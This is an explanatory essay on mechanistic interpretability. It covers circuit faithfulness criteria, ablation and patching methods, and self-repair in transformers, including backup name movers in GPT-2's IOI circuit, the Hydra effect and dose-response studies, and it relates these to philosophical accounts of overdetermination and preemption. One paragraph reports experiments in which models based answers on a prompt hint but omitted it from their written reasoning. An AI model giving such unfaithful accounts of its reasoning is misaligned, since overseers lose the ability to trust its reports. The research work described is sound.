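# Can One Explanation Be Faithful to a Computation with Many Redundant Pathways?

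## Circuits, ablation and what it means for an explanation to be faithful

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that explains a neural network's behaviour by finding the internal parts that produce it. A finished explanation might name a few dozen parts of a language model, describe what each does, and include experiments showing that the model's answer depends on them. Networks are often redundant, meaning that several parts can produce the same output. Removing one part may therefore change little, and different explanations can pass the same tests.

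*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) points out that researchers already have all the low-level causal facts, in the sense that they can inspect every weight and every activation (the values a part outputs on a given input). They still lack a simpler account that people can follow and that matches those facts. An account is faithful if it matches them, and most of the difficulty lies in defining "matches".

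### The residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each into a vector, a long list of numbers. That vector is the start of the residual stream, a running total that the model keeps at every token position. Each layer then adds to this total. An attention layer contains several attention heads, each of which takes information from the stream at some positions and adds it to the stream at another. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer computes a new vector from the stream at each position separately and adds it to the stream there. After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding converts the total into a score, called a logit, for each possible next token. A higher logit means a more probable token.

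The residual stream, as Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it, is simply the sum of the original vector and everything the layers have added:

final stream = token embedding + sum of all head outputs + sum of all MLP outputs

The unembedding is linear, but a rescaling step comes just before it. If that scale is held fixed, each logit is also a sum, with one term per component. A component here is any part of the model that a researcher can intervene on separately, such as a head, an MLP layer, a single neuron or a direction in activation space.

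Many attention heads can contribute to the same logit because their outputs are summed. Ten heads can each add a little, two can add exactly the same thing, and another can subtract. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, Gao and Gao (2026) measured how widely these contributions are spread in models of three to four billion parameters that label sentences with arbitrary words after seeing examples in the prompt. They scored each answer by the log-probability of the right label minus that of the wrong one, in nats (one nat multiplies the odds by about 2.7). In Qwen3-4B, no head directly contributed more than 0.2 nats, so an answer with a margin of 1.3 nats needs at least seven heads. The actual number was higher, because when they changed the prompt so that the other label became correct, fourteen heads accounted for half of the resulting change in score and forty-six accounted for 80 per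 cent.

### Circuits and the IOI task

A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections, proposed to explain one behaviour. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) define it operationally as a sparse subgraph that recovers a substantial fraction of the model's performance on a task. They add that the circuit a researcher finds depends on how the researcher draws the graph, selects the connections and measures success.

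The most studied example comes from Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*. They examined GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with twelve layers of twelve heads each, on prompts like this one:

> When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to

The model should continue with "Mary", the indirect object of the last clause, so the task is called indirect object identification, or IOI. The usual measure of performance is the logit difference, the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Over 100,000 such prompts, GPT-2 small averaged a difference of 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 in favour of the right name. It gave the right name the higher logit 99.3 per cent of the time.

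The logit difference suits a network whose components add their outputs together. If a component raises the logits of both names equally because any name would fit there, its effect cancels out. Probabilities are less suitable because the same change in a logit can affect them very differently. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) note in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by one percentage point or by forty, depending on the starting probability.

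Wang and colleagues proposed a circuit of 26 heads that finds the names, discards the one that occurs twice and outputs the one that remains. Duplicate-token heads detect that "John" has appeared before. S-inhibition heads (S for subject) then lower the attention that later heads give to "John". Finally, three name-mover heads attend to "Mary" from the end of the prompt and copy the name into the output. These are heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, where the first number is the layer and the second the head, both counted from zero. The circuit also contains negative name movers, which make the name they attend to a less likely output, and backup name movers, which take over the copying if the main ones are removed.

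### Ablation and patching

A claim about a component needs experimental evidence. The basic experiment is ablation, in which researchers replace the component's output with something else and see what changes. No value is a neutral "off", so they use one of three substitutes.

- Zero ablation sets the output to zero. Zero is an arbitrary value, though, and later components may depend on the average output as a constant. Wang and colleagues found the results noisy.
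- Mean ablation uses the component's average output over a set of reference prompts. For IOI these kept the sentence templates but contained three unrelated names, as in "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for". The average preserves the fact that a name should come next and removes the information about which name.
- Resample ablation uses the component's output from a run on one other input.

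The choice of ablation method partly decides what a circuit explains. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, showed this on tiny transformers compiled from known programs, where the right answer should be beyond dispute. In one of them, one connection carries only information about token positions, which is the same for every input. Zero ablation destroys this information, so the connection belongs in the circuit, but resample ablation replaces it with identical information, so the connection can be left out. The same program therefore has two correct circuits, and choosing between them requires deciding whether working out positions is part of the task.

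Activation patching copies a component's activation from a run on one input into a run on another. It uses a clean prompt, on which the model shows the behaviour, and a corrupted prompt that differs in some relevant detail. Noising inserts one activation from the corrupted run into the clean run. If the behaviour breaks, the activation that was replaced was necessary. Denoising inserts one activation from the clean run into the corrupted run. If the behaviour returns, the inserted activation was sufficient.

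Heimersheim and Nanda warn that noising and denoising are not symmetric. Suppose two heads, A and B, feed a third component. If the third component needs both heads, noising either one breaks the behaviour, but denoising only one doesn't restore it because the other is still corrupted. If the component needs only one of them, denoising either head restores the behaviour. Noising either head then has no effect, so a researcher who only noised one head at a time would conclude that neither mattered.

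### Direct and total effect

Changing one component changes the input of every component after it, so its effect depends on whether the later components can change in response. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) defines the two cases as follows. Let Y be the output on a given prompt, z the component's normal value, z′ its replacement, and m the normal values of all other components.

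total effect = Y(z′, others recomputed) − Y(z)

direct effect = Y(z′, others held at m) − Y(z)

An ordinary ablation measures a component's total effect. Passing the component's own output through the unembedding gives a good approximation of its direct effect. Wang and colleagues used a similar measure to find the name movers. They replaced each head's output only along paths to the logits that pass through no other head, and looked for the largest drops in logit difference. Where the total effect is smaller than the direct effect, later components have made up part of the loss, which is called self-repair. Without self-repair, one would expect the total effect to be at least as large as the direct effect, because damage spreads to later components.

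### Three criteria for a circuit

To run a candidate circuit C in a model M alone, a researcher ablates everything outside C. F(C) is the average logit difference that results, F(M) is the average logit difference of the intact model, and C∖K is the circuit with a set of components K also removed. Wang and colleagues set three requirements for a circuit.

**Faithfulness.** The circuit alone should perform like the model:

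|F(M) − F(C)| should be small.

**Completeness.** The two should stay alike when the same components are removed from both. For every subset K of C:

|F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| should be small.

**Minimality.** The circuit should contain no passengers. For every component v in C there should be some set K of other circuit components such that

|F(C∖(K ∪ {v})) − F(C∖K)| is large.

A model with two heads shows why the first requirement, faithfulness, is not enough. Suppose a later step adds 3 to the logit difference if it gets a signal from head A, head B, or both, so F(M) = 3. The circuit {A}, which leaves out B, also scores 3 when run alone, so it is perfectly faithful. To test completeness, we remove K = {A} from both the circuit and the model. The circuit is now empty and scores 0, but the model still has B and scores 3. This gap, the largest possible here, shows that the circuit is incomplete because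 it omits B.

The circuit {A, B} passes. It also shows why minimality needs the set K: removing A alone doesn't change the score, so A seems unnecessary, but removing A after B lowers the score by 3. If the two heads had each contributed 1.5 instead, the circuit {A} would have scored 1.5 against 3 and failed the faithfulness test. That test therefore detects when a circuit omits a head that contributes part of the score, but not when it omits a substitute for a head it already includes.

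On GPT-2 small, the 26-head circuit came within 0.46 of the model's logit difference of 3.56, recovering 87 per cent of its performance. A cruder circuit, without the backup and negative name movers, came within 0.1, so it scores better on faithfulness alone despite being less complete. The larger circuit did better on completeness, tracking the model much more closely when Wang and colleagues removed random subsets or whole classes of heads. But 26 heads have some 67 million subsets, too many to try, and a greedy search for damaging ones found sets that opened a gap of up to 3.09 from the model even for the larger circuit. Wang and colleagues say that this circuit fails the hardest tests. Every head passed the minimality test, though some contributed only about 1 per cent of the original logit difference.

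Minimality also has several definitions, some stricter than others. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) points out that a circuit can break when any single component is removed, yet still work when several are removed together. For example, suppose three heads write +3, +3 and −3, which sum to 3. Removing any one head changes the sum, but removing one positive head and the negative head leaves it at 3.

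Checking every subset is infeasible, so much recent work replaces completeness with a test that needs less computation: remove the whole circuit and see whether the behaviour disappears. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) still calls this completeness, while *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) calls a closely related score "kill". The circuit {A} above would fail the test, because B survives the removal. Some real circuits fail it too. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) reports a 20-neuron circuit for each of 16 short story prompts. Fourteen of these circuits reached at least 95 per cent on faithfulness, but only eleven cut the probability of the predicted word at least fivefold when removed. So at least three circuits could reproduce the prediction even though it did not depend on them.

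All these scores depend on arbitrary choices about how to ablate, so a faithfulness score means little without knowing what replaced the missing parts. Miller and colleagues re-tested the IOI circuit with other reasonable choices, such as ablating connections instead of whole heads, and the 87 per cent score changed a great deal. The variant closest to the original hypothesis gave a median well over 100 per cent. When Gao and Gao replaced all other heads' outputs with averages over ordinary text, their circuit's margin fell from +1.13 nats to −0.79, about the same as for a random set of heads (−0.83) or no heads at all (−0.82). When they used averages from closely matched prompts, the test again distinguished a good circuit from a random one.

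### Other uses of the word

Researchers also use "faithfulness" to assess chain-of-thought, the reasoning a language model writes out before its answer. The explanation being tested is then the model's own text. Work on both circuits and chain-of-thought cites Jacovi and Goldberg's 2020 definition, quoted in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026), that a faithful interpretation "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction". *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) makes this more exact by requiring that the prompt influence the answer only through the written reasoning. Written reasoning is often unfaithful. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites experiments in which models frequently based their answers on a hint in the prompt but left the hint out of their stated reasoning. A circuit can be faithful when the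 model's written reasoning is not, and vice versa.

The causal faithfulness condition is a different concept, the assumption in causal inference that causally connected variables are also statistically dependent. Below, unqualified "faithfulness" means the match between an explanation and what happens inside the network.

When a network has several routes that could each produce the same output, can an explanation leave some out and be faithful, or must it include every route and how each can replace the others? If different explanations pass the same tests, which ones can people use to predict, monitor and correct an AI system?

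## Self-repair: what happens when a component is removed

Researchers first noticed self-repair in GPT-2 small's indirect object identification (IOI) circuit. The model still picks the right name after losing all three name mover heads, because backup name movers take over. Wang and colleagues pointed out that this makes it harder to find a complete mechanism, because the damaged model shows a different structure from the intact one.

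That result came from one task in one small model. Later work examined how common such repair is, which components produce it, and whether those components start working only after another is removed.

### The Hydra effect

McGrath and colleagues looked for the same behaviour in a much larger model, a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepMind's Chinchilla. They used prompts that test factual recall, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. For each layer, they compared its direct effect on the logit of the model's top answer with its total effect, which they measured by resample ablation with 15 other prompts.

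On most prompts and in most layers, the total effect was the smaller of the two, so later parts of the network were compensating for some of what was removed. Outside the late layers, the two measures barely correlated, so a layer could look important by one measure and unimportant by the other.

To find out what made up the difference, McGrath's team ablated one layer and then measured the direct effect of every other layer again. In one example, after they ablated attention layer 18, attention layer 20 added substantially more to the top answer's logit than before, while the other attention layers hardly changed. Many of the late MLP layers lower that logit in the intact model, and they lowered it less after the ablation. A logit can therefore recover because a later component adds more or subtracts less.

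They called the first of these the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when someone cuts one off. They admit the name is a little too strong, because sometimes only one head grows in importance and the compensation is partial.

This model was trained without any form of dropout, a method that switches off random parts of a network at each training step so that it can't rely on any one of them. Dropout would be an obvious explanation for such spare capacity, but this model shows that a network can develop self-repair without being trained with parts missing.

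### Single heads on ordinary text

A whole attention layer is a lot to remove, and factual prompts are a narrow sample of text. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated heads one at a time, in several families of models, on general text of the kind used in training. For the correct next token they measured

self-repair = change in logit − change in the head's direct effect

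Suppose a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit. If nothing compensates, ablating the head should lower the logit by 0.5. If the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

A typical head matters on only a few tokens, so Rushing and Nanda looked at the 2 per cent of tokens where each head's direct effect was largest. On those tokens, many heads in the later layers showed self-repair, in every family of models. The repair was usually incomplete, so ablating the head still lowered the logit a little. Rushing and Nanda take some comfort from the fact that a few components matter far more than the rest, because an important head will usually still stand out even if repair hides much of its effect.

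However, repair varied widely around these averages. For the same head, it could be negligible on one token and larger than the head's whole direct effect on another, so that the model did better without the head. Some heads in Pythia-410M, a model with 410 million parameters, had large direct effects that did not predict the damage from ablation at all. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair probably has no single clear mechanism, but they identified two things that contribute to it.

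### LayerNorm and anti-erasure

The first is LayerNorm, the rescaling step that comes before the unembedding. It divides the residual stream by a number S that is proportional to the stream's length as a vector. A head that favours the right answer often writes in a similar direction to other components, so ablating it tends to make the stream shorter. The divisor falls to a smaller number S′, and everything left in the stream counts for more. If no other component responds, the result is

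change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in the head's direct effect

Suppose a head has a direct effect of 1 on a logit of 10, and S/S′ is 1.02. The first term is +0.2 and the second is −1.02, so the logit falls by 0.82 instead of 1. Nearly a fifth of the loss has disappeared, although no other head or MLP layer has changed its output. Rushing and Nanda could isolate this effect in the last layer of Pythia-160M, where the heads have no later head or MLP layer to compensate for them. Zero-ablating one of these heads could even raise the logit of the correct token when the head's direct effect on that logit had been positive.

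LayerNorm's contribution to self-repair is hard to measure. Rushing and Nanda took the tokens where each head mattered most and calculated LayerNorm's repair as a percentage of the head's direct effect. After capping each percentage between 0 and 100, they got an average of about 30 per cent across many layers. They treat this as a sign that the mechanism matters rather than a precise measurement, because the percentages become extreme without the cap. Elsewhere in the paper they describe the 30 per cent as a share of self-repair, which is a different quantity.

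The second mechanism is anti-erasure. An early component P adds x to a logit, and a later component N, which responds to P, subtracts 0.7x, so together they add 0.3x. Ablating P also removes N's subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3x, although P's direct effect was x. The 0.7x difference counts as self-repair. The late MLP layers in Chinchilla behaved like N, and Rushing and Nanda traced the behaviour to individual neurons.

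A few neurons often did most of the self-repair. After ablating one late head in Llama-7B, whose layers have 11,008 neurons each, the researchers found that the final-layer neuron that compensated most restored at least a tenth of the head's direct effect on more than 40 per cent of the tokens they examined. The neurons varied from prompt to prompt, though. When they ablated a head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten that compensated most on more than 16 per cent of tokens. Many other neurons also changed slightly, in both directions, and their changes largely cancelled out.

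Neither mechanism requires a backup component, because LayerNorm is an arithmetic operation and an anti-erasure neuron is already active before the ablation. Rushing and Nanda also doubt that the backup name movers are a separate kind of head, because on general text those heads sometimes copy names with nothing ablated. When they gave the backup heads the residual stream that the name movers normally read, the backup heads began copying names. One interpretation is that an earlier signal in the stream triggers both groups, and the name movers usually respond first and cancel it.

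### Conditional co-ablation

Ablating heads one at a time is a poor way to find backups, because removing a backup changes little while the main heads are working. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method for finding them. It starts from a primary set, the components whose backups the researcher wants to find, and takes four steps.

1. Ablate one candidate component in the otherwise intact model, and measure how far the output changes.
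2. Restore the candidate and ablate the whole primary set. The output of this damaged model is the new baseline.
3. Ablate the candidate as well, and measure how far the output moves from the new baseline.
4. Subtract the first measurement from the second, and rank all the candidates by the result.

In symbols, with u for the candidate and S for the primary set, the score is

score(u) = size of u's effect with S removed − size of u's effect with S present

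The "size" is an average squared change in the logits of the whole vocabulary, weighted towards tokens to which the intact model assigns high probability. Because of the subtraction, a component equally important in both conditions scores zero, however important it is.

A small example shows why the second condition is necessary. Suppose the logit difference is 3 if either the primary head or its backup is present, and 0 if both are absent. A third head has no effect.

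| Heads ablated | Logit difference |
|---|---|
| None | 3 |
| Backup | 3 |
| Irrelevant head | 3 |
| Primary head | 3 |
| Primary head and irrelevant head | 3 |
| Primary head and backup | 0 |

The backup and the irrelevant head have the same entries in the first three rows and differ only in the last two. Gradients don't distinguish the two heads. While the primary head is present, a small change in the backup's output doesn't affect the answer, so its gradient is zero, like the irrelevant head's. If the two heads also have the same activation, any score based on one component at a time in the intact model must be the same for both. Gong and his co-authors prove this with a similar construction.

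The real backups in GPT-2 small are slightly easier to detect. On prompts from a single IOI template, the intact model's average logit difference was 2.57, and removing the three name movers lowered it by only 0.28. Removing the name movers and the eight documented backups together lowered it by 1.9 times the sum of their separate effects.

Gong and colleagues then ranked the other 141 heads and checked where the eight backups fell in the ranking. They scored the ranking by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which here is the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen non-backup head. A random ranking scores 0.5. Their method scored 0.941, and the best standard method that used only the intact model scored 0.665. Using only the damaged model, without the subtraction, scored 0.758.

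The backup heads respond to the loss of the name movers in particular, not to any sufficiently large disturbance. A control experiment tried 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, damage to the logit difference and overall change in output. Using each of these as the primary set gave an average AUC of 0.40, which is below chance.

Another possible objection is that the test is circular, because Wang and colleagues identified the backups by removing the name movers. Gong and colleagues therefore made a second list of heads that attend to the right name and copy it but contribute little, which they identified without removing anything. Their method scored 0.983 on that list, compared with 0.444 for single ablation.

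They also showed that the backups account for some of the repair. With the name movers ablated, they held the eight backups at their normal outputs to prevent the backups from responding, and the logit difference fell by a further 0.57.

Two results show the method's limits. Only four of its eight highest-ranked heads were documented backups. In twelve tests that included other mechanisms, its scores agreed with a direct measure of repair in eleven, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. The method works very well on the circuit for which it has labels but is a much weaker general predictor.

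### Every ablation as a dose

All these experiments remove something and see what changes. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that this procedure makes a permanent feature of the network look like a reaction. An ablation compares only two states, intact and removed, so it can't show whether a component switched on at some threshold or had been responding in proportion to the signal all along. Researchers have to weaken the signal gradually to tell the difference.

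They did this in four instruction-tuned models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families. The task was to judge a statement true or false, and each true statement had a false partner that differed in one detail. In every model they found a "core" of one or two neurons that carried slightly more than half of the total effect on the verdict. They then set the core's activation to

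m + λ(a − m)

where a is its normal value on the statement and m is halfway between that value and its value on the partner statement. They call λ the dose. At λ = 1 nothing has changed. At λ = 0 the core no longer distinguishes true from false, and at λ = −1 it has the value that belongs to the opposite statement.

At each dose they measured the contribution of a later direction, such as a single neuron or one output channel of a head. They replaced its activation with the value it takes on the partner statement under the same treatment, and recorded how much of the margin in favour of the right verdict disappeared. A positive contribution means that the direction supports the verdict, and a negative one means that it opposes it. Within the normal range, from λ = 1 to λ = −1, they found approximately

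E(λ) = own + γλ

Here "own" is the contribution that does not depend on the core, and the slope γ measures how strongly the direction responds to the core. The paper calls the direction a relay if γ is positive, because it passes on the core's signal, and a counterweight if γ is negative, because it opposes that signal.

One neuron in Mistral has an own value of about −0.39 and a slope of about −0.40. Its contribution in the intact model is −0.79, which opposes the right verdict. The contribution is −0.39 at λ = 0 and about zero at λ = −1. Someone who compared only the intact model with λ = 0 would see the contribution rise by 0.40 and might conclude that the neuron had compensated for the loss. On the straight-line account, the neuron's contribution follows the same rule throughout and rises because the signal it opposes is weaker.

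The shape of the response distinguishes the two explanations. A component that switches on when the core fails should stay flat as the core weakens and start to rise only past some point. A linear response changes as soon as the core weakens, so its slope is already nonzero at λ = 1, before any intervention.

Ahmad and colleagues fitted the line at doses of 1, 0 and −1, then tested it at ½ and −½. The median error was 9 per cent of a direction's full range. The lines explained between 65 and 91 per cent of the variation at the new doses, depending on the model. At doses beyond λ = −1, the response levels off and the line no longer fits.

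Of the 81 directions that the core could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. Of these, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. This test checks only whether there is a slope, and the evidence that the response is straight is weaker. According to the appendix, a gentle curve through the same three points predicted the half doses considerably better than the line did. But the curvature is small, and a smooth response that begins as soon as the signal weakens counts against a switch even if it isn't perfectly straight.

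The slopes also have some basis in the network's weights. A direction's slope tends to be steeper the more closely the core's output aligns with what the direction reads from the residual stream, with rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.82 in the four models, as expected of a permanent connection. However, the same alignment predicts a direction's ordinary contribution about as well, so it isn't independent proof of the slope.

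Ahmad and colleagues then tested the IOI circuit, using two of the name movers, 9.6 and 9.9, as the core and exchanging the two names between paired prompts. Ten heads of the circuit come late enough to respond. Seven of them followed the law, all as counterweights. Head 10.7, one of the negative name movers, had the steepest slope, −0.89, and the next steepest was −0.13. Two heads labelled as backups, 10.1 and 10.6, showed no measurable response. The tenth head, 11.10, had a curved response, which became nearly straight when they controlled 10.7 as well as the core. The count of seven is fragile, because two of these heads fail the test if the data from the intact model are left out.

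The dose account could also explain the noise that Rushing and Nanda found. With resample ablation, the dose depends on which other prompt the researcher draws. That prompt may leave the signal almost unchanged or reverse it, so even a regular response would look erratic. This explanation is plausible, but Ahmad and colleagues tested it only on their own narrow tasks, and the variation across general text may have other causes.

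### Why the LayerNorm estimates differ

Rushing and Nanda put LayerNorm's share at about 30 per cent, while Ahmad and colleagues put it at no more than 4.5 per cent. These figures come from different interventions and describe different quantities, so they need not conflict.

Rushing and Nanda deleted a head's contribution, which usually shortens the residual stream, so LayerNorm amplifies everything left in it. Ahmad and colleagues replaced one value of the core with another. The replacement can be as large as the original, so the stream need not get shorter. At stronger doses in Gemma and Qwen, the stream grew longer on true statements, and LayerNorm then reduced the other components' effects. Ahmad and colleagues say that their low figure does not apply to deletions.

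The percentages also have different denominators. Rushing and Nanda compared LayerNorm's effect on the entire logit with the direct effect of one head. In the example above, rescaling a logit of 10 by 2 per cent restored 0.2, a fifth of the direct effect of a head worth 1. Ahmad and colleagues measured the share of the change in one later neuron that came from rescaling. A 2 per cent rescaling changes a neuron's contribution of −1.4 by less than 0.03, whereas the neuron of about that size that they examined in Gemma changed by 1.9. Their 4.5 per cent is the highest figure among three such neurons, each from a different model, and it occurred at a dose far outside the normal range. Within that range, the highest was 0.6 per cent.

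In a third measurement, Gong and colleagues deleted heads while holding LayerNorm's scaling at its normal values. The documented backups kept 81 per cent of their growth. Rescaling therefore accounts for roughly a fifth of the backups' measured growth after a deletion, and the rest needs another explanation.

### Backups or counterweights?

The remaining disagreement is about what the backups do before anyone removes the name movers. Gong and colleagues describe the backups as dormant, while Ahmad and colleagues describe a connection that is always active. Some of the best evidence for the second view comes from the experiments by Gong and colleagues.

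The eight backups are not strictly dormant in the intact model, where together they directly add 0.57 to the logit difference. They are also easy to find there, without ablation, by comparing pairs of heads. Ranking heads by how closely their output size follows that of the name movers across prompts gives an AUC of 0.93. This doesn't contradict the proof about dormant backups, which covers only scores that treat each component separately.

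Gong and colleagues also reduced the name movers' output in steps of a quarter rather than all at once. At each level, they measured how much further the logit difference fell when they also ablated a backup. The further losses were 0.047, 0.062, 0.076, 0.090 and 0.104, rising almost linearly by 0.014 or 0.015 per step. If the backup switched on only after a serious loss, its effect would have stayed flat for the first step or two.

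"Counterweight" is a slightly misleading word for the backup name movers, because they contribute to the right answer. Their negative slope means only that this contribution rises as the name movers' contribution falls. Head 10.7 is a counterweight in the ordinary sense, because it lowers support for the right name, and lowers it less when the name movers are weaker.

When Gong and colleagues removed the name movers, the model lost a direct contribution of 2.52. The backups' contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68, a gain of 1.11, and that of the other 133 heads rose from −0.77 to +0.39, a gain of 1.16. Slightly more than half of the recovery among the heads therefore came from outside the documented backups. Gong and colleagues don't divide the group of 133 further, but it includes both negative name movers, and one of them, head 10.7, is a likely source of the gain because of its steep slope.

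Conditional co-ablation tends to miss this part of the repair. It ranks components by how much their effect grows. A head that opposes the answer less than before has a smaller effect, so it falls towards the bottom. The anti-erasure neurons in Rushing and Nanda's experiments would often fall there too.

The dose experiments have a different gap because they change only the part of the core's signal that differs between two paired prompts and keep the part that the prompts share. If a backup responds only to whether some name has been copied, exchanging one name for another may hardly affect it. This could explain why head 10.6 showed no measurable slope, even though its direct contribution rose from 0.07 to 0.21 in Gong's experiment after the name movers were deleted. The explanation is uncertain, partly because the two teams measured different effects. Ahmad and colleagues concede that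 their law would not cover a component that has almost no influence in the intact model and becomes active only after an ablation, and that their results do not rule out such a component.

On present evidence, most of the repair that researchers have traced to particular components comes from parts that were already active and respond by degrees. A true switch, which does nothing until another part fails, remains possible, but nobody in these studies has clearly shown one. Philosophers of causation treat such a backup as a case of preemption. Because it affects only what the model would do if damaged, one could reasonably leave it out of an account of how the intact model reached its answer, just as one might leave out a second circuit that contributed nothing on the prompt in question. A counterweight should be included, because it affects the answer on every ordinary run. Yet the cruder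 IOI circuit, which scored so well on faithfulness, left out head 10.7, which was already pushing against the right name in the intact model.

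## Redundant causes and the limits of removing one thing at a time

Ablation rests on the old idea that removing a cause should also remove its effect. The philosopher David Lewis (1973) built a theory on this idea in *Causation*. In his theory, when two events both happened, the second causally depends on the first if it would not have happened without the first.

Redundancy defeats this test in two ways. In overdetermination, two or more causes act at once, and each would have been enough alone. Suppose two rocks hit a bottle at the same moment. The bottle would have broken if only one had hit it, so its breaking doesn't depend on either rock, although nothing else broke it. In preemption, one cause produces the effect, but a second would have produced it otherwise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) gives the example of two assassins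 who aim at a dictator. One fires, and the other sees this and holds back. The first assassin plainly killed the dictator, but he would have died without her because the second would have fired.

Lewis therefore treated dependence as sufficient but not necessary for causation, and defined a cause as the start of a chain in which each event depends on the one before. The bullet in mid-flight depends on the first assassin, and the death depends on the bullet, because by then the second assassin has already lowered his gun. A researcher can do much the same in a transformer. If head B is inactive because it reads head A's output, the researcher can subtract A's contribution from the residual stream after B's layer has run, when the change can no longer affect B.

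Chains don't help when the alternative stays available until the very end. Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's arrives first. Billy's rock is on its way throughout her rock's flight, so the breaking never depends on hers. Lewis thought people's judgements about overdetermination were too unclear to test a theory against.

### Two components in numbers

Let the output Y be 1 if a behaviour occurs and 0 if it does not, and let components A and B each be 1 when active and 0 when removed. An OR gate gives Y = 1 if at least one of them is active. With both active, removing A lowers Y by 0 and so does removing B, but removing both lowers it by 1. The interaction term measures how far the joint result departs from the sum of the single ones:

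interaction = drop from removing both − drop from removing A − drop from removing B

For the OR gate this is 1 − 0 − 0 = 1. For an AND gate, which needs both components, it is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1.

In the preemption version, B is active only when A is silent. The intact system has A = 1, B = 0 and Y = 1. Removing A switches B on, so Y stays at 1. Removing B also leaves Y at 1 because B was already silent.

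| Structure | Remove A | Remove B | Remove both | Interaction | Remove A, hold B at its actual value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Preemption | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| AND | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Additive (0.5 each) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

OR and preemption agree in every column except the last. Someone who only removes components and reads the output can't tell them apart, however many combinations they try. They must also hold B at its actual value. In the preemption case that value is 0, so removing A takes Y to 0, which shows that A was producing the output. In the OR gate it is 1, so removing A leaves Y at 1. In the terms used for self-repair, A's total effect is zero in both structures, but its direct effect is zero only in the OR gate.

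### Halpern's definition of actual causation

Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, made this freezing step part of a definition of actual causation, which concerns what caused one particular event rather than what tends to cause events of that kind. One or more variables X, with the values they actually had, are a cause of an outcome if:

1. X had those values and the outcome occurred.
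2. There is some set W of other variables, possibly empty, such that the outcome disappears when we give X different values and hold W at its actual values.
3. X is minimal, so no smaller selection from X meets the first two conditions.

If a cause contains several variables, each is "part of a cause".

In the preemption example, A is a cause because changing it removes the outcome when B, the set W, is frozen at 0. B is not a cause, because changing it from 0 to 1 doesn't remove the outcome. In the OR gate, A alone fails the second condition because B remains 1 whatever we freeze. Changing both removes the outcome, so the pair is the cause, and A and B are each only part of it. Halpern concludes the same about a forest fire that either lightning or a dropped match would have been enough to start.

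Halpern and Judea Pearl's earlier definitions instead count each of the two as a cause in its own right, as does one by Christopher Hitchcock that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes. These definitions let us hold B at a value it did not actually have, such as 0, and then check whether A matters. Conditional co-ablation does the same when it removes the main heads before testing the others. This is a good way to find redundancy, but it is not evidence that a component contributed in the intact model, because a fully preempted backup would also pass. The earlier Halpern–Pearl definitions need a further clause to exclude such a backup.

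Halpern's verdicts also depend on which variables the model contains. If we describe the bottle using only the two throws and the breaking, Suzy and Billy are symmetrical, and Suzy is only part of a cause. She becomes the cause once we add variables for whose rock hit. Adding variables can also change the verdict on the fire. Suppose we record whether it started from lightning alone, the match alone, or both together. Both were present, so the first two variables are 0. If we hold them at 0 and remove the lightning, there is no fire in the model, so lightning is now a cause by itself. Halpern defends this result on the ground that anyone who includes such variables cares how the fire came about. An interpretability researcher faces the same choice between explaining the fact that a model answered "Mary" and explaining how it arrived at that answer.

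Whether something counts as a cause also depends on which values each variable can take. In *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality*, Dyrkolbotn (2017) imagines that Jane gives Bob half a lethal dose of poison and Julie gives him a whole one. If Julie's only alternative was to give half a dose, Bob survives only if both women act differently, so Jane is part of the cause. If Julie could also have given nothing, changing her action alone saves him. Julie is then a cause by herself and Jane is no longer part of any cause, although nobody's actual behaviour has changed. Dyrkolbotn regards this as a defect in the definition.

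The choice of ablation value creates the same problem in a network. Zero ablation corresponds to no dose, while mean ablation may leave half a dose in place, so whether head A counts as part of the cause can depend on what the researcher substitutes for head B. Dyrkolbotn proposes treating a possible cause as preempted only if there is independent evidence that something blocked it, which avoids some hasty conclusions. By that standard, finding that removing a head changes nothing does not show that the head was an inactive backup, because it might have been one of two heads doing the same job.

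### Path sets and cut sets

Talking about single causes becomes awkward with more than two components, and two terms from reliability engineering are easier to use. A path set is a set of components that can produce the behaviour on their own. A cut set is a set of components whose removal is enough to stop the behaviour. Either kind of set is minimal if every component in it is needed.

| Structure | Minimal path sets | Minimal cut sets |
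|---|---|---|
| A OR B | {A}, {B} | {A, B} |
| A AND B | {A, B} | {A}, {B} |
| Any two of A, B, C | {A, B}, {A, C}, {B, C} | {A, B}, {A, C}, {B, C} |

All the components here are active and none affects another, so the minimal cut sets are exactly the causes under Halpern's definition.

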